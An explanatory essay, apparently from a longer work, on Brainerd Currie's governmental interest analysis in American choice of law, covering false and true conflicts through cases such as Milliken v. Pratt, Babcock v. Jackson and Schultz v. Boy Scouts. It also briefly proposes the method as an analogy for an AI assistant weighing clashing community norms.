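# Governmental interest analysis, false conflicts and clashes between community norms

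## How courts choose between laws, and what Currie changed

Governmental interest analysis is a method for deciding which state's law governs a dispute that involves several states. Brainerd Currie, an American law professor, developed it in a series of articles in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and it changed how most American courts handle such disputes. A judge using the method asks what purpose each law serves and whether that purpose is relevant to the people and events in the case. Sometimes only one law's purpose is relevant, so the conflict between the laws is merely apparent.

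Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. One chatbot may serve people from hundreds of communities, each with its own norms, meaning shared standards of acceptable conduct that members enforce on one another, usually without legislation. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to rework something she wrote for a bereavement group, whose members never challenge one another's accounts of an illness, into a post for a forum on medical evidence, whose members expect a source for every factual claim. The group's norm seems to forbid the assistant to question her account, and the forum's norm seems to require it. Such clashes may not always be real. Perhaps the group's norm exists so that grieving people can talk freely there, in which case a post for other readers hardly affects that purpose. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply interest analysis to community norms, so the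 argument for doing so has to draw separately on the legal literature and on AI research.

### The territorial method

Judges have long had to choose between the laws of different communities. Every American state has its own law of contracts, property and torts (civil wrongs, such as carelessly injuring someone), and people live their lives across state lines. If everything in a dispute happened in one state, between people who belong to it, the judge applies that state's law. If some of the events or people have ties to another state, the judge has to make a choice of law, that is, decide which state's law governs. The forum is the state whose court hears the case. A person's domicile is the state where he or she legally belongs because of a settled home there.

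If courts always applied their own forum's law, a plaintiff with several courts available could choose the law by choosing the court, and the same accident would have different legal consequences depending on where the plaintiff sued.

The wording of statutes gives courts limited help in deciding which law applies. Legislatures write about "any person" or "every employer" with local cases in mind, and seldom mention people or events elsewhere. *Choice of Law as Statutory Interpretation* (Vázquez and Bogue, 2025) cites Justice Robert Jackson's 1953 remark on a federal statute that gave a claim to "any seaman" injured at work. Jackson observed that, read literally, it would cover a deckhand on a Chinese junk that had never left Chinese waters. No judge reads the statute that way, so courts have to look beyond a law's words to determine its reach, meaning the range of people, places and acts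 to which it applies.

Until the middle of the twentieth century, American judges chose which law to apply by location. They applied the law of the place of injury to a tort, the law of the place where a contract was made to the contract, and the law of the place where land lay to the land. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, set out these rules in its first Restatement of Conflict of Laws. (A Restatement is a systematic summary of an area of law that courts often follow but are not bound to.) The Institute began work on it in 1923 under Joseph Beale of Harvard and adopted it in 1934 (Vázquez 2016, *Introduction to Symposium on the Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws*).

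The rules rested on a theory of "vested rights". A legal right arose in the state where the last event necessary to create it took place, and courts everywhere else then had to enforce it. A careless act gives nobody a claim until it hurts someone, so in tort the last event was the injury. Beale also held that only a state's own law applies to events inside its borders. On that view, two states' laws can never both cover the same event, so a judge only has to determine where it happened.

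A hypothetical case shows where this can lead. State B's legislature has capped the damages a boat owner must pay an injured passenger at $50,000, because insurance premiums were making local owners give up boating. State A has no cap. Two friends who live in State A, and insure their boat there, take it out on a lake that crosses the border. One steers carelessly and the other breaks her back, with losses of $200,000. If the accident happened on State B's side, a court using the territorial method applies the cap, even if the court sits in State A. The injured woman goes without $150,000 that she would have recovered had the accident happened three hundred metres further east, in State A. That money stays with an insurer of State A drivers and boaters, and the premiums of State B's boat owners do not change.

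Vázquez and Bogue find the theory behind the method unconvincing, but they grant that it promised certainty and the same result wherever the plaintiff sued. A judge needs to know very little to apply it, and does not have to ask why State B has a cap.

### Currie's proposal

Legal realists, who distrusted results deduced from abstract ideas such as sovereignty, attacked the territorial rules from the 1930s on. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) and *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), made clear that each state could settle its own choice-of-law rules within loose constitutional limits. State judges were now free to abandon the old rules, but they had no complete alternative until Currie offered one.

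Currie proposed that courts choose between laws by interpreting them. When a purely local case falls at the margin of a statute, judges ask what the statute is meant to achieve and apply it if doing so would serve that end. Currie held that they should do the same when the case has foreign elements; the process, in his words, "is essentially the familiar" one of construction or interpretation. The judge first works out the purpose of each law by looking at the local problem it addresses, then asks whether applying the law to these parties and events would advance that purpose. If it would, the state has what Currie called an interest in having its law applied.

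In the lake example, State B's cap is meant to keep boating affordable for its boat owners. No State B owner is involved in the case, so applying the cap would not serve that purpose. State A's rule of full compensation, we can suppose, is meant to spare injured residents from bearing losses that others caused. The injured woman is a State A resident, so applying that rule would serve its purpose. Since only State A's purpose is at stake, its law governs, and the boat's location does not matter.

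Currie's early example was a Massachusetts rule, now long gone, that made married women's contracts unenforceable. He didn't defend the rule, but he took its purpose to be protecting married women and asked which ones Massachusetts meant to protect. "Why, those with whose welfare Massachusetts is concerned, of course", he answered, meaning those who lived there. The rule should therefore cover a Massachusetts wife who signed a contract in Maine, but not a Maine wife who signed one in Massachusetts. The territorial method gives the opposite answer in both cases.

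That analysis appeared in *Married Women's Contracts* (1958). Currie also published *Survival of Actions*, *On the Displacement of the Law of the Forum* and *The Constitution and the Choice of Law* that year. In late December 1958 he presented a more general paper to a round table of law teachers in Chicago, which the *Duke Law Journal* printed the next spring as *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws* (1959). He wrote in its opening lines that he had until then been prudent enough to stay mostly with specific cases, and he called the move to general principles a "hazardous enterprise". He published *The Verdict of Quiescent Years* in 1961 and *The Disinterested Third State* in 1963, and also in 1963 collected his articles as *Selected Essays on the Conflict of Laws*. He died in 1965, at 52.

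Currie's approach was less new than he seems to have thought, according to Vázquez and Bogue, who point out that judges of the territorial school also took themselves to be interpreting statutes. They cite *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 1892. Alabama had abolished the rule that stopped workers from suing an employer over a fellow worker's carelessness. The statute did not mention injuries outside the state, and Carroll had been injured in Mississippi. The court used the territorial rule to supply the missing words, reading the statute as though it began "When a personal injury is received in Alabama", so Carroll could not use it. Currie was also not the first to look to purpose. In the sixteenth century, the French jurist Guy de Coquille had argued that a law's reach should depend on the apparent purpose of those who made it.

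Vázquez and Bogue are right about the history, but Currie's change was still a large one. Under his method, a judge must identify the purpose of Alabama's statute before deciding how far it reaches, which the old method did not require. The method's weakness, which critics have pressed hard, is that a legislature that never thought about out-of-state cases may have had no purpose concerning them. Currie's two steps sort cases into what are now called false conflicts, true conflicts and unprovided-for cases.

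### Where the method stands now

American courts began to move away from the traditional rules in the early 1960s. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Choice-of-Law Methodologies* (2022) lists the methods used in the fifty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. According to this list, more than half of the 52 jurisdictions had dropped the place-of-injury rule by 1978 and the place-of-contracting rule by 1985. In 2022, nine still followed the place-of-injury rule and ten the place-of-contracting rule. The annual survey of American decisions by Coyle, Dodge and Simowitz (2024), *Choice of Law in the American Courts in 2023*, also lists nine states that keep the place-of-injury rule, and reports no change of method anywhere in 2023.

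Georgia is one of the nine, and a case from that survey shows that the boating example is realistic. A truck hit and killed two Georgia residents at the roadside in South Carolina. The driver also lived in Georgia, his employer was a Georgia corporation, and UPS, which the families also sued, had its headquarters there. South Carolina's law still governed. It allowed punitive damages for wrongful death and Georgia's did not, but the Georgia Court of Appeals held that this difference alone was no reason to depart from the rule. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Choice of Law* notes that judges in states that kept the territorial rules have often softened them. Georgia's highest court, however, has recently narrowed its main exception.

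Most of the states that left the old rules did not adopt Currie's method whole, and few use it in nearly pure form today. Vázquez and Bogue describe California as one of the last, at least for torts, and even its courts have replaced Currie's way of resolving true conflicts. The most popular approach is the American Law Institute's second Restatement, of 1971, which about half the states follow. Under it, a judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the disputed issue. In a tort case, the judge looks at where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties have their domiciles and where any relationship between them was centred. The judge then assesses these contacts in light of an unweighted list of general considerations, which includes certainty, predictability, ease of application and, reflecting Currie's influence, the policies of the forum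 and of "other interested states".

Courts that say they follow the second Restatement often adopt more of Currie's approach than its text requires. Reppy, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, found that many of them add a step for false conflicts in tort cases. If the issue is who should bear a loss and both parties are domiciled in the same state, these courts apply that state's law instead of the law of the place of injury, so the woman injured on the lake would get her $200,000.

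Any count of states by approach is therefore rough. Rhode Island's supreme court has used at least four different mixtures of approaches in tort cases since 1968, sometimes changing from one decision to the next. Federal courts have almost entirely abandoned Currie's method. The US Supreme Court now presumes that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress has indicated otherwise. At least 22 states have a similar presumption for their own statutes, although several of them, including California, still weigh state interests when the law in question is judge-made.

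Vázquez and Bogue report that most of the world outside the United States still follows the traditional approach. An older article, *Interest-oriented Analysis in International Conflict of Laws*, found criticism of the American methods particularly strong in civil-law countries, where private law rests on comprehensive codes. Some established scholars there dismissed these methods as a thinly disguised way of always applying the forum's law.

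The American Law Institute is writing a third Restatement, and its members approve the text in parts. The Institute's project page, *Conflict of Laws* (2015, since updated), lists approvals in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025. The Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 members approved a sixth draft, which covers parts of the law on trusts, contracts, agency and business organizations. The Institute scheduled another meeting of the project's advisers for 5 November 2026. Until the official text appears, an approved draft counts as the Institute's current position, and lawyers may cite it in court.

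The American Law Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022) divides choice of law into two steps. The judge first decides which states' laws reach the facts and then, if more than one does and they differ, which of them should have priority. The draft keeps Currie's view that the first step is ordinary interpretation but drops most of his procedure, calling its details "complex and contested". If neither the statute nor the courts of the state that enacted it have settled its reach, a judge may presume that it applies to everyone and everything within the state and to the state's own people elsewhere.

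The drafters' reasons are largely practical. The first Restatement's rules were predictable but often seemed arbitrary, and the approaches that replaced them gave more sensible answers that lawyers found hard to predict. The drafters want answers that are both sensible and predictable, so they surveyed how courts resolve recurring kinds of conflict and turned the results into fixed rules. In tort cases, they tell judges not to do their own interest analysis because, in their view, the rules already embody one. If conduct and injury occur in the same state, that state's law governs issues about conduct, such as the standard of care. If the parties share a domicile, the law of the domicile governs issues about persons, which include many immunities from suit.

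If states adopt the new Restatement as widely as they did the second, Vázquez and Bogue expect it to hasten the decline of Currie-style interest analysis. Courts would still reach many of the results his method produces. For example, a judge who classed State B's damages cap as an issue about persons would apply State A's law to the two friends because both live there, without having to ask what the cap was for.

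## What it means for a state to have an interest

A judge who follows Currie's own method has to ask what State B's cap was for, because a state has an interest only where applying its law would serve that law's purpose. This meaning of "interest" is narrower than the everyday one. The boat's location on State B's side of the border did not by itself give the state an interest in the lake accident, and a resident's wish to win does not give a state an interest either. The case has to involve a person or event of the kind the rule covers, and that person or event has to belong to the state.

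### The steps of the method

1. Isolate the issue on which the states' laws differ.
2. State the purpose of each state's rule on that issue, as it would appear in a purely local case.
3. Ask whether each state's connection to the parties or events means that applying its rule would serve that purpose.
4. Count the states for which the answer is yes.

A conflict is false if only one state has an interest and true if two or more do. If no state has an interest, the case is unprovided for.

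Isolating the issue matters because courts sometimes consult foreign law for reasons unrelated to a clash of policies. Currie gives the example of a New York employee who dies at work. The woman claiming compensation as his widow married him in Italy, so the court may have to consult Italian law to decide whether she was his wife. New York's compensation statute still determines what a widow receives, and Italy has no policy about industrial accidents in New York. Currie confined his method to cases where a court looks to foreign law for the rule that decides the dispute.

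In the second step, a judge can describe a purpose narrowly or broadly, and the choice may decide the case. Nebraska limited the interest that lenders could charge on small loans. At first it refused to give effect to loans made in other states at somewhat higher rates, as though the purpose were to spare its residents any charge above its own limit. Later it accepted such loans if the other state's law was "similar in principle" to its own. Currie approved of the change. He took the real purpose to be the broader one of keeping charges within a reasonable range. A loan that complied with another state's similar statute did not offend that purpose, so there was no conflict to resolve.

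Richman (1982), in *Diagramming Conflicts*, turned the third step into a drawing. He gave each state a column listing the people and events that belonged to it, and drew an arrow from each rule's policy to the person or event the policy concerned. A state has an interest if the arrow from its rule's policy stays inside its column, but not if the arrow crosses into the other column.

The arrow's direction depends on the policy. In one of Richman's examples, *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a Mexican family sued a Californian driver over a fatal crash in California. Mexico limited damages for wrongful death to less than $2,000, and California had no limit. The court read Mexico's limit as meant to save defendants from ruin, so that arrow pointed to where the defendant lived. It read California's rule as meant to deter bad driving, so that arrow pointed to where the driving happened. Both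 places were in California. Richman adds that a judge has to work out the policies before drawing the arrows.

In his 1959 instructions, Currie tells the judge to start with the forum's law and to apply it if the forum has an interest, whatever the other state's interest may be. The judge examines the other state's policy only "if necessary". A judge who stops after finding a forum interest knows which law to apply, but may not know whether the conflict was real.

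A judge sometimes cannot determine which states have an interest. In *Walton v. Arabian American Oil* (1956), a man from Arkansas sued a Delaware company in New York over an injury in Saudi Arabia. New York plainly had no interest. Whether Saudi Arabia had one depended on what its law provided, which neither side established. Currie would have let the plaintiff recover under New York law unless the company showed that Saudi Arabia had an interest.

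In *Interest Analysis and the Presumption of Forum Law* (1989), Kramer argues that this contradicts Currie's principle that courts should handle multistate cases like local ones. In a local case, if the defendant challenges a claim, the plaintiff must point to some law that supports it or lose. Kramer would have dismissed Walton's claim on the same ground. That seems right as a matter of consistency, though it makes the outcome depend on how well a party's lawyers researched foreign law.

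### Sarah Pratt's guarantee

Currie's example of the married woman came from *Milliken v. Pratt*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1878. In 1870 Daniel Pratt, who did business in Massachusetts, asked Deering, Milliken & Co. of Portland, Maine, for credit. The firm wanted his wife, Sarah, to guarantee his debts up to $500. She signed the guarantee at home in Massachusetts, and Daniel mailed it to Portland. By October 1871 he owed $560.12, which he did not pay. Sarah refused to pay the firm, and in 1875 it sued her in Massachusetts.

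The two sides agreed on the facts, so the only issue was whether a married woman could bind herself in this way. A Maine statute of 1866 made a wife's contracts as binding as a single woman's. In 1870, Massachusetts law let a wife make contracts about her own property, business and earnings but did not let her stand surety for her husband or anyone else.

The Massachusetts rule looks like a protection for wives, presumably against husbands who press them to sign. The rule's scope supports that reading, because a Massachusetts wife could already run a business on her own account but still could not bind herself by a contract that benefited someone else. Maine's rule, on the simplest reading, protects creditors who have relied on a wife's signature. Releasing Sarah Pratt would serve the Massachusetts purpose because she lived there, and holding her to her promise would serve Maine's because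 the firm was in Maine. Both states therefore have an interest, and this is a true conflict.

In *Milliken v. Pratt*, Chief Justice Gray instead held that the contract was complete only when the firm had received the guarantee in Portland and acted on it. That made Maine the place of contracting, so Maine's law applied and Sarah Pratt had to pay. His main reason was commercial. People constantly did business across state lines by letter and through agents, and if lenders had to find out every customer's domicile and its law, the delays could "greatly cripple" such trade.

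Gray considered the purpose of the Massachusetts rule but set it aside. He allowed that a state in which wives could make no contracts at all might have a policy so settled, "for the protection of its own citizens", that its courts should not let another state's law override it. But Massachusetts was no longer such a state, because in 1874, after Sarah Pratt had signed but before the firm sued, its legislature had given wives the power to contract with anyone except their husbands. Gray concluded that no public policy prevented the court from enforcing the guarantee.

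Because of this change in the law, the number of interested states depends on which date the judge uses. By 1878 Massachusetts no longer had its protective purpose, so using that date leaves only Maine's purpose at stake and makes the conflict false, while using 1870 makes it true. The earlier date seems better, because a legislature that allows wives to give guarantees in future need not have meant to bind those who had signed while the old rule protected them.

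In *Union Trust Co v. Grosman* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a wife domiciled in Texas whom a creditor had sued there on a guarantee she gave in Illinois. The Court assumed that the guarantee would have been void under Texas law had she given it in Texas. It thought it "extravagant" to suppose that Texas courts would help her make her property there liable, contrary to Texas law, just because she had signed in another state. The Court added that a suit in Illinois would have raised broader issues. Currie cited the decision as an example of how judges avoided the territorial rules when those rules led to results they did not want.

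### Sixteen versions of the case

The wife and the creditor in such a case may each live in either state. On the reading above, Massachusetts has an interest whenever the wife lives there, and Maine has one whenever the creditor lives there.

| Wife's domicile | Creditor's domicile | States with an interest | Result | Mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | False conflict | 3 |
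| Massachusetts | Maine | Both | True conflict | 4 |
| Maine | Massachusetts | Neither | Unprovided-for case | 4 |
| Maine | Maine | Maine | False conflict | 3 |

The place of contracting and the forum can also be either state, so each pairing of wife and creditor covers four cases, making 16 in all. Neither fact changes the result, because neither is relevant to either rule's purpose. Two of the 16 are local cases, one entirely in Massachusetts and one entirely in Maine, with no choice of law to make. Of the 14 mixed cases that remain, six are false conflicts, four are true conflicts and four are unprovided for.

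A court that applies the law of the place of contracting gets four of the six false conflicts wrong. If a Massachusetts wife signs a guarantee for a Massachusetts lender while both are in Maine, the territorial rule binds her without benefiting any Maine creditor. If a Maine wife and a Maine lender sign in Massachusetts, the rule releases her at the lender's expense, though there is no Massachusetts wife to protect. Each situation counts twice because the creditor could sue in either state. One of Currie's main complaints about the old rules was that they could result in "defeating the interest of one state without advancing the interest of another".

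A rule that always applied the law of the wife's domicile would get all six right. Currie still rejected it because he thought it would be inconvenient for commerce and would consistently put the "obsolete" policy ahead of the "progressive" one. In all four true conflicts the wife lives in Massachusetts, so the rule would always release her.

Currie seems to have grouped the cases slightly differently. In 1959 he imagined that Massachusetts had emancipated its wives and Maine had not. If a Massachusetts wife then gave a guarantee to a Maine merchant, he wrote, there would be "no conflict, and no problem". This is the table's third row with the states' names exchanged, where neither state has an interest. Grouped as he suggests, the 14 mixed cases divide into ten without a conflict and four with one. A separate label for unprovided-for cases is still useful, because a judge cannot resolve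 them by looking to the purpose of one of the laws, as in a false conflict. Currie had already discussed unprovided-for cases in *Survival of Actions*.

He may also have had a different purpose in mind for the more liberal law. Maine's chief justice, Appleton, wrote in *Mayo v. Hutchinson* (1870) that the legislature had been "gradually enlarging the rights and extending the liabilities of married women", and did not describe the 1866 statute as a measure for creditors. This suggests that the statute was meant, at least partly, to let Maine's wives run their own affairs. A judge might also think that Maine's legislature wanted people to be able to rely on any contract made in Maine, whoever the creditor was. An Oregon court attributed a similar purpose to California in a case that Richman discusses.

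With the Massachusetts purpose held fixed, each reading of Maine's purpose gives a different count of the same 14 cases.

| Purpose of Maine's rule | False | True | Unprovided-for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Maine creditors | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Free Maine wives to make contracts | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Protect Maine creditors and make contracts made in Maine reliable | 6 | 6 | 2 |

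If Maine's rule exists only to benefit Maine wives, every conflict is false, because the wife lives in one state or the other and only that state has an interest. Sarah Pratt should then have won in any court, since the statute the firm relied on was not meant for a Massachusetts wife. The share of false conflicts therefore ranges from six in 14 to all of them, depending on the purpose attributed to Maine's rule, even though the facts and the wording of both laws stay the same.

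Vázquez and Bogue illustrate a false conflict with *Milliken*, which they describe as a dispute between a Maine wife and a Massachusetts creditor in which the court refused to enforce the contract. In the reported opinion, the wife is from Massachusetts, the creditor is from Maine, and the court enforces the contract. Even on the facts they describe, with the contract made in Massachusetts, the conflict is false only if Maine's rule exists at least partly for wives. If it exists only for Maine creditors, or only for contracts made in Maine, neither state has an interest.

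### Does a law's purpose settle its reach?

Currie assumed that a judge can use a law's purpose to work out which people and events it covers. Vázquez and Bogue mainly argue that legislators seldom leave enough for a judge to do this. Legislators usually had only local cases in mind, so a judge can find only the purpose they had for those cases. In Massachusetts, that purpose was to protect wives from guaranteeing other people's debts. This is equally compatible with covering Massachusetts wives wherever they sign, all wives who sign in Massachusetts, or only Massachusetts wives who sign in the state.

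In 1961 Currie wrote that a court should try to decide the question as it believes the legislature would have decided it, had the legislature foreseen the problem. Few lawyers of the time would have found this odd, because the dominant approach to statutes already taught judges to interpret a statute so as to advance its purposes. That approach was the Legal Process School's, associated with Henry Hart and Albert Sacks.

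In *Interest Analysis and the Myth of Legislative Intent* (1980), Lea Brilmayer argued that the "interests" of interest analysis do not capture what legislators actually preferred. Three years later, two Chicago scholars took opposite sides on the wider question. Richard Posner thought that judges should put themselves in the legislators' place and work out how they would have wanted the statute to apply to the case at hand, a method he called imaginative reconstruction. Frank Easterbrook thought this impossible for a body with many members, because legislators who agree on a text may have had different aims, and the text is often a compromise between them. He argued that nobody can know what bargain they would have struck on a question that never came to a vote, so judges should not extend a statute to matters the legislators did not settle.

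The Massachusetts rule shows how strong this objection is. Suppose its legislators had voted on whether the bar should protect a Massachusetts wife who gave a guarantee in Maine. Some would surely have wanted to protect her. Others might have worried that out-of-state firms would stop giving credit to Massachusetts shopkeepers. Still others might have expected the courts to go on applying the law of the place of contracting. Gray cited earlier Massachusetts decisions that had enforced contracts made elsewhere even though Massachusetts law prohibited such contracts. If there is any evidence of what the legislators expected, it is those decisions, and they count against Currie's answer.

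Courts have largely accepted the critics' view when they interpret statutes for other purposes. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court expressly refused to guess how Congress would have dealt with a situation it had never considered. Most states have also moved away from the Legal Process approach in ordinary cases. Those that keep interest analysis therefore interpret statutes in multistate cases by a method they increasingly avoid elsewhere. Vázquez and Bogue regard this as an anomaly.

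They argue only that Currie's method cannot claim to be more faithful to legislators' preferences than other methods. It does not follow that some other method is more faithful. When a statute doesn't specify where it applies, a judge has to decide how far it reaches. A judge who presumes that it stops at the state's border adds to the statute as much as one who presumes that it extends as far as its purpose. The objection also has less force against judge-made rules, since judges who adopted a rule for a stated reason can work out how far that reason extends. Informal norms have no legislature either, but often nobody has stated a reason for them.

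A defender of interest analysis can therefore give up the claim about legislators' preferences and argue that the method fills a gap sensibly, by applying a rule only where it does some good. Kay (2008), who studied under Currie at Chicago and taught the subject at Berkeley, recalled her conviction that his approach was the most constructive way of thinking about an "intractable problem". This defence is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for Currie, who insisted that judges should interpret laws and leave the weighing of states' interests to legislatures. If the judge has to choose among several plausible purposes, and the choice determines whether Maine has an interest at all, it becomes hard to separate interpreting from weighing.

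The draft third Restatement avoids the guesswork by presuming that a law applies to everything within the state and to the state's own people elsewhere. In the passage that Vázquez and Bogue quote, the draft adds that this presumption is especially suitable when the law would protect or benefit a domiciliary.

Applied at its full breadth to the 14 mixed cases, the presumption gives very different results from Currie's. Massachusetts law reaches the case if the wife, the creditor or the place of contracting belongs to Massachusetts, and likewise for Maine. Only one law reaches the case when all three belong to the same state and the creditor has sued in the other, which happens twice. In the other 12 cases both laws reach the facts, and the judge has to decide which takes priority. No case is unprovided for. Under the draft, judges need not look for the laws' purposes at this stage, but they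 face three times as many cases of competing laws as under Currie's method on the simplest reading. A judge may presume less, since the draft says "may", and the remark about protecting or benefiting a domiciliary suggests when to do so. To follow that suggestion, however, the judge has to consider whom the law is for.

### Whom does a protective law protect?

Even if everyone agrees that the Massachusetts rule exists to protect wives, limiting it to Massachusetts wives is a further step. Currie thought this step so obvious that he added "of course", but the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely disagreed. In *Choice of Law and the State's Interest in Protecting Its Own* (1981), he objected to the assumption that a state cares more about protecting its own residents than about protecting other people. A legislator who thinks that husbands press their wives into ruinous guarantees has no evident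 reason to mind less when the wife lives in another state. The federal Constitution's privileges and immunities clause, in Article IV, and its equal protection clause also restrict a state's freedom to treat outsiders worse than its own people. Ely thought it strange to base choice of law on a preference that states are often forbidden to act on.

If the Massachusetts rule exists to protect all wives and Maine's rule to protect all creditors, applying either rule serves its purpose wherever the parties live. All 14 mixed cases then become true conflicts, so the method no longer identifies any false ones.

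Some courts had read such laws as Currie did. *Immovable property*, a chapter on the law of land, describes a New Hampshire Supreme Court decision about a mortgage that a married woman had given. The court read its state's rule as meant to protect wives domiciled in New Hampshire from pressure by their husbands, rather than to regulate transfers of New Hampshire land. It saw no reason to extend the protection to wives elsewhere, and upheld the mortgage. Gray's phrase about a state protecting "its own citizens" reflects the same assumption. Currie therefore did not invent the limit, but that does not make it fair. In the New Hampshire case, an outsider lost a protection that a local wife would have had.

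Currie had anticipated part of Ely's objection. In 1959 he wrote that there was "no need to exclude the possibility of rational altruism". A state that makes local industry pay all the social costs of its business might well do so wherever the harm occurs and whoever suffers it. He also accepted that the Constitution restrains states from favouring their own people, and he expected his method to give those restraints new importance. He credited the territorial rules with rarely discriminating, because they apply regardless of who the parties are.

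On this account, the limit to a state's own people is a starting point that evidence can displace. Most statutes contain no such evidence, for the reason Vázquez and Bogue give, so the limit usually applies. This does not answer Ely's question of why judges should start there.

A better answer comes from the continental jurists whose views Gray reports, and then rejects, in his opinion. They held that each state is best placed to judge how far its own married women may act independently, because it knows their circumstances and customs. On that view, a Massachusetts court that declines to protect a Maine wife is accepting her own legislature's decision about how much protection she needs, rather than treating her as less important. The limit then rests on respect for the other state's authority over its own people, which is easier to defend than favouritism.

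This answer works well for rules about a person's capacity to make contracts, but it is less convincing for rules that protect people who rely on a contract. A Massachusetts lender who accepts a Maine wife's signature in Portland relies on it as much as a local lender would, and it is hard to see why knowledge of local customs should make Maine's legislature indifferent to whether a lender is paid. Gray's practical objection also still applies, because the lender may not know where the wife is domiciled and can be surprised by a limit that seems respectful to her home state.

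Ely's objection is weakest against rules meant to control conduct. In *Hurtado*, a Mexican family gained from California's unlimited damages. The court treated the rule as a deterrent to careless driving, which is equally dangerous on a California road whoever the victim is, so it did not have to assume that California favored its own residents.

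## False conflicts: when only one law's purpose is at stake

In a false conflict, two states' rules would decide an issue differently, but only one state has an interest in having its rule applied, so the judge can apply that state's law without defeating the purpose of the other's. The definition applies to each issue separately, so one accident can raise a false conflict over damages and a true conflict over the standard of driving.

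Lawyers also use "false conflict" for cases in which the states' laws are identical, or differ in wording but lead to the same result. George (2004), in *False Conflicts and Faulty Analyses*, cites a 1967 note in the *California Law Review* that found at least seven meanings of the term. When the laws lead to the same result, a judge can see this by comparing them, and neither party loses by the choice. Comments in the second Restatement advise the judge to treat states with the same rule as one state. In Currie's kind of false conflict, the choice of law decides who wins, and the judge has to know the purpose of each rule.

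### Georgia Babcock's weekend trip

The best-known example is *Babcock v. Jackson*, which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided in 1963. On 16 September 1960, Georgia Babcock left Rochester, New York, for a weekend in Canada with her friends Mr and Mrs William Jackson. All three lived in Rochester, and they went in Mr Jackson's car. Some hours later, in Ontario, he apparently lost control, and the car ran off the highway into a stone wall. The crash seriously injured Babcock, who sued him for negligence when she got back to New York.

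Ontario had a guest statute, under which a vehicle's owner and driver were not liable for injuries to anyone riding in it unless it was carrying passengers for payment. New York had no such law, and its legislature had repeatedly refused to pass one. The trial judge applied the law of the place of the accident and dismissed Babcock's claim, and the first appeal court agreed.

The Court of Appeals reversed that decision, five to two. Judge Stanley Fuld first identified the issue as whether a guest could recover from a host for a wrong that nobody disputed. If the parties had disagreed about whether Jackson drove with due care, he wrote, it would be "almost unthinkable" to look to any law but Ontario's, which regulates driving on Ontario's roads.

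Fuld relied on a survey of Canadian legislation in a Toronto law journal, according to which the guest statute was meant to stop passengers and drivers from colluding to defraud insurance companies. He thought it obvious that this meant the insurers of Ontario defendants. Jackson kept his car in New York and had undoubtedly insured it there, so Ontario had "no conceivable interest" in denying Babcock a remedy. New York's rule made careless drivers compensate their guests, and both driver and guest were New Yorkers. On these facts, only New York's rule would serve its purpose if applied. In Richman's drawing of the case, the arrow from Ontario's policy crosses into New York's column, where the insured car was.

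Fuld considered the laws' purposes, but he also counted contacts, noting, for example, that the trip had begun in New York and was to end there. He called Ontario's interest "at best minimal" in one paragraph and found no conceivable interest in the next. But even a minimal interest makes the conflict a true one, though lopsided, and the judge then has to weigh the two sides. In later cases the court considered only the contacts related to the laws' purposes, which in practice were the parties' domiciles and the place of the tort.

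Judge Van Voorhis, dissenting, dismissed phrases such as "center of gravity" as catchwords. He asked what a court would do about a car whose passengers came from several states, some of which barred guests' claims while others required proof of gross negligence. Interest analysis may well lead to different results for those passengers after the same crash, but Fuld thought it worse that, under the old rule, a passenger's right to recover depended on where along the journey the crash happened.

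In *Reich v. Purcell*, Chief Justice Traynor (1967) used similar reasoning for the Supreme Court of California, though without the term "false conflict". A woman named Reich was driving from Ohio to California with her two children when she collided in Missouri with Joseph Purcell, a Californian on his way to a holiday in Illinois. She and one of the children died. Missouri capped damages for wrongful death at $25,000, while Ohio and California had no cap. The two sides agreed that damages for her death would be $55,000 without the cap, so $30,000 depended on the choice of law.

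Traynor read Missouri's cap as meant to spare defendants excessive financial burdens, a concern he called "primarily local". Purcell was a Californian, so the cap protected no Missouri defendant. California had no cap to protect him, and the Reichs moved there only after the accident. Traynor refused to count the move because doing so would encourage forum shopping. Only Ohio had an interest at stake, in full recovery for its residents, so the family got the $55,000.

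### Conduct and loss in *Schultz*

New York courts have since turned Fuld's remark about driving into a general distinction between rules that regulate conduct, such as standards of care, and rules that allocate losses after a wrong has occurred, such as caps on damages and immunities from suit. The law of the place where the wrong occurred usually governs conduct, because people there rely on it when deciding how to act and because enforcing it deters others. For loss-allocating rules, the parties' domiciles matter most, and the law of a shared domicile usually governs. The draft third Restatement draws a similar line between issues about conduct and issues about persons.

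The distinction works only if a judge can tell which kind of rule is at issue. New York's highest court divided over that question in *Schultz v. Boy Scouts of America* (1985). Richard and Margaret Schultz lived in New Jersey with their two sons. Edmund Coakeley, a Franciscan brother, taught the boys at school and led their scout troop. The parents alleged that he sexually abused both boys at a scout camp in upstate New York in 1978 and continued to abuse the younger, Christopher, in New Jersey. Christopher took his own life in 1979. The parents sued the Boy Scouts and the Franciscan order for negligently appointing Coakeley and keeping him on, alleging that both had reason to know that another scout camp had dismissed him for similar conduct.

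New Jersey made charities immune from negligence claims by the people they served, and New York had abolished such immunity almost thirty years earlier. The Boy Scouts had their headquarters in New Jersey at the time of the abuse but moved to Texas in 1979. The Franciscan order was an Ohio corporation.

The court applied New Jersey's law by five votes to one, and the parents lost. Judge Simons, writing for the majority, treated immunity as a loss-allocating rule whose purpose was to encourage charitable work in New Jersey. He reasoned that the family and the Boy Scouts had both made their home there and had to accept the burdens of its law along with the benefits. New York had some interest in deterring future wrongs, but he thought it "considerably less" because no party lived there and the rule in conflict did not regulate conduct.

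Judge Jasen replied in dissent that two rules conflicted and that Simons had considered the purpose of only one. When New York's judges abolished charitable immunity, they wrote that damages both pay the injured person and give "warning that justice and the law demand exercise of care". By that reasoning, New York's rule exists partly to make charities careful about whom they send to New York with children, wherever the children live. Jasen also doubted that New Jersey still had much of an interest, since neither defendant was still based there.

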